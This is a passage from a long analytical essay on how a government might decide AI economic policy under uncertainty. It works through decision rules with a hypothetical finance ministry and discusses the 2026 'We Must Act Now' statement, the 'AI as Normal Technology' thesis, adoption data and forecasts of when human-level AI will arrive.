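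Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a compromise in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Their rule uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The ministry calculates each policy's expected loss, the sum of p(s) × L(a, s) over all scenarios, under every distribution p in the set. It then chooses the policy whose highest expected loss is smallest. This is the ordinary expected-value calculation if the set contains one distribution, and it gives the same result as maximin if the set contains every possible distribution.

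Suppose a sceptical adviser gives the three scenarios probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and a worried one gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 11 under the sceptical adviser's probabilities and 46 under the worried adviser's. The corresponding losses are 8.75 and 22.5 for modest preparation, and 36 and 26 for mobilisation. The ministry compares each policy's higher expected loss (46, 22.5 and 36) and chooses modest preparation because its figure is the lowest. This takes both advisers' views into account without averaging them into a forecast that neither holds.

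The ministry still has to decide whose probabilities to include, and a single extreme view can determine which policy it chooses. If the worried adviser gave the little-change scenario a probability of zero and the largest scenario 70%, the highest expected loss from modest preparation would rise to 39.5. The highest expected loss from mobilisation would still be 36, based on the sceptic's probabilities, so the ministry would mobilise.

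### How the choice of scenarios settles the result

Minimax regret and maximin lead to different policies in the current table, but they can lead to the same one if the list of scenarios changes. Suppose the ministry decides that ten industrial revolutions is too far-fetched and drops that scenario. The worst losses become 40, 15 and 40, and the largest regrets become 25, 5 and 40, so modest preparation is now the best choice under both rules.

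Suppose the ministry instead keeps all three scenarios and adds a fourth with a still larger change, in which the losses are 1,000 for doing nothing, 500 for modest preparation and 50 for mobilisation. These are also the policies' worst losses across the four scenarios. Their largest regrets are 950, 450 and 40, respectively, so both rules now favour mobilisation.

In both cases the ministry has changed its list of scenarios without learning anything about AI. The two rules treat the new scenario the same whether its chance is one in three or one in a billion. An expected-value planner who otherwise shared the sceptical adviser's views would mobilise only if the new scenario had a chance of about 6% or more. Leaving a scenario off the list therefore has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including one can have the same effect as giving it a high probability.

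How institutions choose their scenarios therefore matters. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers, and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is sensible for a document meant to prompt discussion. But if an official applied maximin to these scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models, the result would reflect the decision to leave those futures out.

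### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that scenario methods hide probabilities instead of doing without them. In the ministry's small test, building the system failed in two futures out of ten, which is easy to read as a 20% risk. If the analysts had also included job losses starting in 2041 and 2045, it would have failed in two out of 16, or 12.5%. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, so the implied probabilities depend on how finely the analyst divides the dates.

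A choice made under maximin also implies probabilities. In the original table, mobilisation has a lower expected loss than modest preparation only if ten industrial revolutions are more likely than little change. A critic can fairly ask a minister who chooses mobilisation whether she believes that.

The scenario sets themselves contain judgements about likelihood. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, but one of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". That counts against *Open Frontier*, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods, yet one of its main takeaways is that scenarios without disruption are unlikely.

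Defenders can reply that the counts are only a way to find out what makes a policy fail. "Building fails when large job losses start before 2032" remains true however many futures the analyst adds. A minister may also have good reason to be more cautious with other people's livelihoods than an expected-value calculation would suggest. People can also agree more easily that a future is too likely to ignore than on whether its chance is 5% or 50%. I think these replies support robust decision making, provided that someone asks at the end how probable the remaining failures would have to be to change the choice. They give much less support to maximin, which has no step for asking that question.

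Another criticism of detailed stories is that detail makes them less likely to come true, as Lifland said of *AI 2027*, but can make them easier to believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's estimates were higher, although two events together can't be more probable than either one alone.

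The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios carry this risk. In one ending of *Plateau*, a fictional company, OmniAI, releases a powerful model with new safeguards in late 2027, and a research collective breaks through them that December. Such detail helps readers notice practical problems that a table of losses would miss. In the story, for instance, small firms end up paying AI companies for protection against attacks that an AI company's release made possible. Hobbs and colleagues reduce the risk by listing reasons to doubt each path alongside reasons to believe it, and by describing two variants of each. A ministry could require the same for any scenario it uses.

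The hardest criticism to answer is that the range of scenarios is arbitrary. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the objection is justified but replies that researchers have methods for finding the scenarios that matter. One such method, used in robust decision making, is to search for common causes of policy failure. This improves on picking scenarios by hand, but it can only search within the ranges that analysts put into the model. If they assume that AI can displace at most a tenth of the workforce, the runs will not show what happens when it displaces half.

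A ministry can learn more by working out where its choice would change. In the original table, suppose mobilisation's loss in the largest scenario stays at 20 while modest preparation's loss varies. Under minimax regret, the ministry switches to mobilisation once modest preparation's loss exceeds 60. Under maximin, the threshold is 40. As with the break-even saving for the income-support system, officials only have to judge whether the loss could plausibly exceed the threshold.

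## The case for preparing now for the largest change

In the ministry's table, full mobilisation wins under maximin only because the largest scenario is on the list. On 13 July 2026 four economists released a statement asking governments to prepare for a change of roughly that kind. "We Must Act Now" is 88 words long and makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
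2. This could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and in far less time. Many people could lose their jobs, and living standards could also rise a great deal.
3. Economists, governments and the heads of technology companies must start work now, both on understanding what such AI would do to the economy and on building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

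### The signatories and the wording

The statement's organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of METR and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, where he heads research on the economics of transformative AI. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* noted that they included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right.

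Economists don't agree this widely about what AI will do. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had surveyed 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). People who disagree that much can all sign a statement about what "may" and "could" happen, because someone who puts the chance of such a transformation at 3% can sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 60%. The ministry's income-support system breaks even at a 10% chance, and the minister can't infer from even 2,000 signatures whether the profession puts the chance above or below that.

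Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate known for his scepticism about AI's effect on productivity, is the clearest example. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he expected AI to be able to do about 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, far from a second industrial revolution, though he thought the disruption would still be huge. He helped revise the text because he didn't feel able to sign the first version. He said his main reason for signing was the closing phrase about steering AI, which he has advocated for more than a decade.

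Karpf argues in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* that hardly any academic economist could disagree with the text. He reads it as a request for research funding, and thinks its main effect is to keep the public talking about an imminent AI future, which suits the AI industry. If he is right, the signatures are weak evidence that the change is likely. They may still show that some sceptics have shifted their views. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that the acceleration in AI's abilities around the end of 2025 had surprised him.

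### The argument in premises

The statement asserts that leaders must act now without arguing for it. The organisers supplied most of an argument in the remarks they released with it, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and it can be set out as four premises:

1. A very large change is plausible within ten years.
2. It would come faster than institutions adapt.
3. Preparation takes years.
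4. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing needlessly.

If all four premises are true, a government should start preparing before it knows whether the change is coming. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, supports the first premise, calling a drastic transformation of the economy "highly plausible" in the Associated Press's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Korinek supports the second and third. He says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

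His claim is true of any measure with a long lead time, but most of his critics would wait only for stronger evidence, not for certainty. Whether that is too late depends on how much warning the evidence gives (a later section tests this formally). Rapid change also limits what preparation can do. If AI transforms the economy in three years, the ministry's five-year project will finish too late even if it starts tomorrow.

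The argument also needs a fifth premise, that the preparation would work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ministry sees a 30% chance of a very large change within ten years. If the change comes, there is a 60% chance that it comes after the new system opens but too fast for the ministry to improvise anything as good. The system has a 50% chance of working as designed. The chance of saving the 20 billion is then 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 9%, so the expected saving is 1.8 billion, slightly less than the 2 billion the system costs. If a pilot scheme raised the chance of the system working to 70%, the expected saving would be about 2.5 billion, which would justify building the system if the pilot cost less than half a billion.

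So a critic can defeat the case for a particular measure by showing that two or three of its premises are somewhat less likely than assumed, without showing that any of them is false.

### Hassabis's standards body

The day after the statement appeared, Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a proposal for the kind of specific action the argument can lead to. He says that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. He expects its effect to be perhaps ten times that of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. He adds that nobody knows for sure what will happen and even the experts disagree, and he wants to use the "precious window" before AGI arrives.

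He proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

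This design suits someone who isn't sure how large the change will be, because the voluntary stage requires fairly little and the more demanding steps come only if the evidence gets worse. The lead time could also be short. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within three days, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

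People who agree that early action is needed can still disagree about its form. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the American aviation regulator, that from its first day could block a model's release. The body Demis Hassabis proposes would review his own company, among others, and would probably get most of its money from the industry, which is a reason to worry about its independence.

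The standards body would do little to help the finance ministry, because it would test models for security risks, and a model that passed every test could still put a million people out of work. Hassabis treats new economic arrangements as a further problem that society as a whole has to solve.

### Smith's objection that the statement names no actions

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. The statement names no policies, and he fears that its organisers will publish some later. The public would then associate the signatories with those policies, so signing now would mean endorsing measures he hasn't seen.

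This objection doesn't dispute any of the four premises. It concerns the step from "prepare" to any particular preparation, and someone could accept every premise and still decline to sign. One can reply that the fallacy requires a specific proposal, which the statement doesn't make, and that some signatories have proposed policies elsewhere. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Acemoglu and Johnson both signed the statement. But the other signatories didn't agree to those nine directions by signing, which is roughly what worried Smith.

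Smith's second objection is that nobody knows how to steer AI towards complementing workers. In 1765, James Watt couldn't have foreseen most uses of steam power, or whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that it would replace human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries then boomed. If inventors are this bad at predicting the effects of their own work, Smith sees no reason to expect a panel of economists to do better. Henderson, in *This is something*, agrees with the statement's first two claims but thinks "steer" sounds a lot like government control.

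These objections apply to the unstated fifth premise, that the preparation would work. Defenders of steering can answer that governments could change incentives without choosing inventions. For instance, if a tax system favours machines over employees, removing that bias lets firms discover where people and AI work well together. Income support needs even less foresight, because the ministry only has to recognise that someone has lost a job. With this answer, defenders can still justify much of the preparation, but they give up the part of the statement that mattered most to Acemoglu.

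Smith also doubts there is an economic problem to prepare for. American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, and one recent study found that firms adopting AI hire more than others in their industry. He concludes that inaction may be the right economic policy, although he wants action on AI's security risks. This is only weak evidence against the first premise, which is about the next ten years, because we can't tell from current employment what much more capable systems will do.

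Some of the data are more worrying. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI's impact on employment, still found no widespread displacement but that the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. It may also be hard to tell which jobs to watch. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people call most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. A government that waits for job losses to show up in the figures will therefore first have to decide which figures to use.

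### Disputes over speed and cost

Another refusal, *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, is by geekway, a friend and long-time co-author of Brynjolfsson's. He accepts that AI will probably become radically more powerful and would use a stronger verb than "may". He also expects AI to transform the economy, but he disputes the "vastly shorter time frame" because he doesn't believe the transformation will be unprecedented by 2030. He also dislikes that the letter mentions risks before benefits, which matters for public opinion but doesn't affect any of the premises.

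The economist Brad DeLong raised a similar doubt about speed when he reposted Smith's essay. He says waves of creative destruction since 1870 have typically taken 30 years, and he isn't convinced this one will take only ten, though he allows it might. If it takes 30, the second premise fails for most measures, because a ministry could wait for the first job losses and still finish a five-year project in time to help most of those affected.

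Supporters can reply that the statement gives no date as early as 2030 and that even a moderate chance of a fast transition may justify preparing. The geekway author partly agrees. His rewritten version of the letter warns that AI's benefits and shocks might come quickly, and asks leaders to start building the capabilities to respond now. But he rejects "upstream governance", meaning new rules and institutions designed before anyone knows what the effects will be. He points out that existing institutions may be good enough and that some interventions may be bad ideas.

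The ministry's system could pass his test, because it would prepare the state to respond to job losses without telling anyone what kind of AI to build. A commenter on his essay doubted that governments can respond quickly, noting that Congress still hadn't acted on social media's harms to children after well over a decade. Such slowness is a reason to build what the response requires in advance, but also to doubt that Congress would do so.

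The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because needless preparation can do much more harm than wasting the money spent on it. Smith cites the collectivisation of agriculture as a warning about governments that remake a whole sector. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote on X that the people who "steered" nuclear power destroyed it, according to Axios. The concern is fair, although collectivisation is an extreme comparison for an 88-word statement. Suppose a rule that slowed the adoption of AI would also save 20 billion if mass job losses came, but would cost 15 billion in lost output whether they came or not. It would break even only if the chance of mass job losses were 75%, compared with 10% for the income-support system. The asymmetry in the fourth premise therefore has to be shown separately for each measure.

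### What the argument still needs

To get from the four premises to a decision, a government needs an estimate of each measure's lead time. The organisers' release says that institutions can't be improvised in the middle of a transformation, but it doesn't say how long any of them takes to build. If a standards body takes months to set up and a payment system takes five years, the government can wait for more evidence before starting the standards body. "Act now" may then be right for the payment system but premature for the standards body.

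The government also needs a list of measures that would be worth their cost even if the change never came. Suppose the ministry's payment system would save 1.5 billion in ordinary recessions, whatever happens with AI. Its net cost would fall from 2 billion to 0.5 billion, and the break-even chance of mass job losses would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Even the signatory who puts the chance of a transformation at 3% could then support building the system, provided that the transformation would cause mass job losses and the system would work and be ready in time.

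## The case for planning on gradual change

If Brad DeLong is right that a transformation like this takes about 30 years, the finance ministry has far more time than "We Must Act Now" implies. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for expecting slow change. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect profound effects that take decades to arrive. They describe this as the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it.

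Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the effects of AI would come gradually even if its abilities kept improving fast. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since one product release has little bearing on how quickly a hospital or a court can change. The minister could accept Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI and still expect most of the job losses in the 2040s or later.

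### Four stages between a new method and a changed economy

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to economic change into four stages. Narayanan's slides based on the essay give an example and a separate measure for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Developing products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product |
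| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys of use |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators |

Hardware, cost and research fashions slow the first stage. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and most now build on a single design, the transformer.

Poor reliability is the main obstacle to turning AI into products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Testing can also mislead developers. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs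 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Once a product works, people still have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day.

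Reorganisation is usually slowest because it requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the problems this causes are obvious. In some fields, faster work may not help much. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

Suppose the stages follow one another and take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years (invented figures), or 25 in total. If AI systems took over AI research and reduced the first stage to zero, the total would still be 23 years. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improving AI, though many of their critics consider it decisive. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

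### Electricity, computers and the record of prediction

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and the share reached half only around 1920. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power through a building designed around them. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on one storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

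Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up strongly only after 1995, more than 20 years after the first microprocessor.

Part of such a delay comes from how productivity is measured, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the same staff later make 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, and statisticians attribute none of that rise to the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore understates progress at first and overstates it later. After adjusting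 for such investments in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

Two precedents are too few to establish a general rule, and historians study these technologies because they turned out to matter. They are still a reasonable starting point for anyone without specific evidence that AI will spread differently.

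Confident forecasts of sudden change have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Forecasts of the technology have sometimes done much better. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was eerily accurate about what AI would be able to do, though it was wrong about the social effects. This supports their view that abilities are easier to predict than consequences. But their own estimate of "decades" is also a long-range prediction about social effects, so the ministry should treat it with the same suspicion.

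### Policy for people who disagree about the future

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't use the ministry's expected-value calculation for an AI catastrophe. They see the chance of one as uncertainty, not risk, in Knight's terms, and note that estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that a compromise between the camps would work, because some measures help in one future and do damage in another. Licences that keep powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate the market. Promoting open models, which anyone can download, spreads power more widely but might make a dangerous system impossible to recall.

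They would start with measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false. Their examples include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour stronger social safety nets, so they might well support the ministry's income-support system while rejecting the forecasts that led officials to propose it.

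Next, they would spend money on reducing the uncertainty. Governments could, for example, fund research into how criminals actually use AI, and count better evidence as a benefit when comparing policies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a non-profit, STABL, to study the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects.

The ministry can estimate what such research is worth. On its earlier figures, there is a 15% chance that mass job losses will begin after the new system opens, and building the system gains 1 billion on average. If officials knew for certain whether those losses were coming, they would build only if the system was needed. The average gain would then be 0.15 × (20 − 2) = 2.7 billion, so certainty would be worth 1.7 billion. A study with a four-in-five chance of giving the right answer, whichever it was, would still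 be worth about 0.8 billion if it finished before construction had to start.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions justified only by speculative risks. They call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's intentions, in the same category. They believe that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

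They made this more precise in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. A measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. By that standard, the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's standards body would need only a modest justification, while a compulsory test before every release would need a much stronger one.

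Their rule is hard to apply consistently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that licensing would gain 10 billion if AI proved hard to control and lose 4 billion if it didn't, and that promoting open models would have the opposite results. Neither measure is safe in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing but would cautiously promote open models, while staying ready to change course. On these figures, their preference makes sense only if the chance of hard-to-control AI is below 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%. They could rightly answer that a licence restricts people's freedom and a subsidy doesn't. But robustness alone gives a reader who puts the chance at 40% little reason to agree with them.

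### Resilience and the example of computer worms

The measures they favour mostly build *resilience*, a system's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Their example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network. Early worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time a 15-year-old could bring down a leading shopping site.

Software became more secure without governments restricting access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. Engineers used automated tools to find more flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got fixes to users faster. Fixing a flaw stops any attacker who relies on it, with or without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to extend these defences to schools, hospitals and power grids, which have far less protection than technology companies.

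The finance ministry's equivalent is a benefit for anyone who loses their job, whether or not AI was the cause. Officials could discover its faults in an ordinary recession, before they had to pay millions of people.

Some dangers can arrive quickly even if adoption is slow. The two authors accept that an attacker can use a new system on the day it becomes available, without reorganising anything. The journalist Derek Thompson made this the dividing line in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to their reply, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary regulation.

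Resilience also requires competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all of these. It hasn't acted even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements. A minister who adopts their approach because it is less drastic than regulation may find it takes more work.

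### What firms are doing with AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI, so the results reflect early adoption but are little help in judging how much firms have reorganised.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* found that 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and a further 39% were experimenting with them. Only 39% reported any effect on the whole organisation's operating profit. These figures are self-reported, and it is hard for firms to separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that happened in the year. Still, McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious motive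 to understate the benefits.

More activity doesn't necessarily bring more profit. At a hypothetical firm, AI lets programmers write twice as much code, but the firm releases only 25% more software. It now writes 60% more code per release. Testing, review and deciding what to build may be slowing releases, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Some of the extra code may also go into better versions or internal tools, which a count of releases would miss.

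### Reasons to expect faster change

Other measures have risen much faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. In the United States, 62% of people reported using it by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Such surveys may undercount use, since people don't always notice AI inside other software.

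Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI isn't the same as using it. A personal computer was a major purchase, whereas anyone can open a chatbot for free. After its first two months, ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

Revenue is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in two years. Some of that money pays for experiments that customers will abandon, but steady growth on that scale would be surprising if customers were getting almost nothing in return.

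AI might also speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system might map a firm's procedures, write the connecting software and train the staff. New firms could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. In the invented timetable above, shortening reorganisation from 15 years to three would cut the total from 25 to 13. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laws, safety testing and the need to experiment on real people and organisations would still slow adoption. That seems right for hospitals, but less certain for an accounting firm competing with a new one where software does most of the work.

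A slow start is also weak evidence about what follows. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will go on to resemble earlier technologies. Its author still grants that the two are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035.

Both camps would have predicted weak figures this early. Suppose an official thinks gradual and rapid change are equally likely, and that a profit figure as low as McKinsey's had a 90% chance of appearing if change is gradual and a 70% chance if it is rapid. The figure should then raise the official's probability of gradual change only from 50% to about 56%.

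### Adoption data that would embarrass each side by 2028

The Census figure alone won't settle the dispute, because if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach about 37% at the end of 2028, which would fit either side's view. Hours of use, profits, finished output and national productivity are better tests, although any thresholds are a matter of judgement.

It would count against the view that change will be gradual if, by the end of 2028, people use AI for more than a quarter of all work hours and two thirds of firms report that it has affected their profit. It would be even stronger evidence against that view if software releases had grown as fast as the amount of code and American productivity had grown by more than 4% a year for two years in a row, faster than in the computer boom after 1995. Firms would then have made in a few years the changes that Narayanan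 and Kapoor expect to take decades.

People who expect rapid change should doubt their view if, by then, human-level AI has been on sale for a year or more but the share of firms reporting a profit effect is still near 40% and software releases have grown far more slowly than the amount of code. If human-level AI hasn't arrived, weak adoption will be evidence against their dates but not against their view of how fast it would spread. They should therefore say now which systems would count as human-level.

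The ministry can help make this a fair test by adding questions about hours of use and reorganised work to its business surveys now. If it waits until 2028, it will have no earlier figures for comparison.

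## How likely human-level AI is by 2035

Forecasters who published in 2026 disagree by more than 20 years about when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow adoption whether it arrives in 2028 or 2048.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated its *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in October. In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares several forecasters' definitions, including the one the Forecasting Research Institute gives its expert panel. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues report its 2023 results. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026)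 includes an answer from the next survey, which researchers completed in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | What has to exist | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Todd) | October 2026 | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Trends and judgement | Over 50% by 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Extrapolation, a model and judgement | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
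| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system that passes four older tests | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Expert panel | Median 2050 |
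| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Survey of researchers | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Survey of researchers | Median 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI that solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Survey of researchers | Median about 2054 |

Two of these forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its 2050 date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%.

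### How much of the spread comes from definitions

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best source for measuring the effect of wording, because the same population of researchers answered two differently worded questions about human-level AI. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time needed for deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that outperformed people at every task could do nearly every job, so most of the gap probably reflects how people respond to the two phrasings. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

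Definitions explain much less of the difference between forecasters. The AI Futures Project has one of the most demanding definitions in the table and also the earliest date. A system that met its definition would also meet most of the Forecasting Research Institute's, though not necessarily the limit on cost. The gap of more than 20 years between their forecasts is therefore mainly due to disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

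Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without explaining what would count as AGI. Benaich marks his own predictions every year, and this one will be hard to mark without a definition. Of his previous ten, he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

### Why the years from 2028 to 2032 matter

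Todd thinks the computing power and research staff that AI companies depend on can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. For that reason, Todd thinks even someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive would be mistaken to consider it equally likely in each of the next few five-year periods.

The computing power available for AI triples every year. Part of that growth has come from giving AI a larger share of the most advanced chip production, which used to go mostly into phones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, now uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. Once that share doubles, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

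Todd estimates that ASML's output could limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power for AI will grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. A ninefold increase, which now takes two years, would take almost five. Electricity is another constraint, because at current sales AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need at least 40%.

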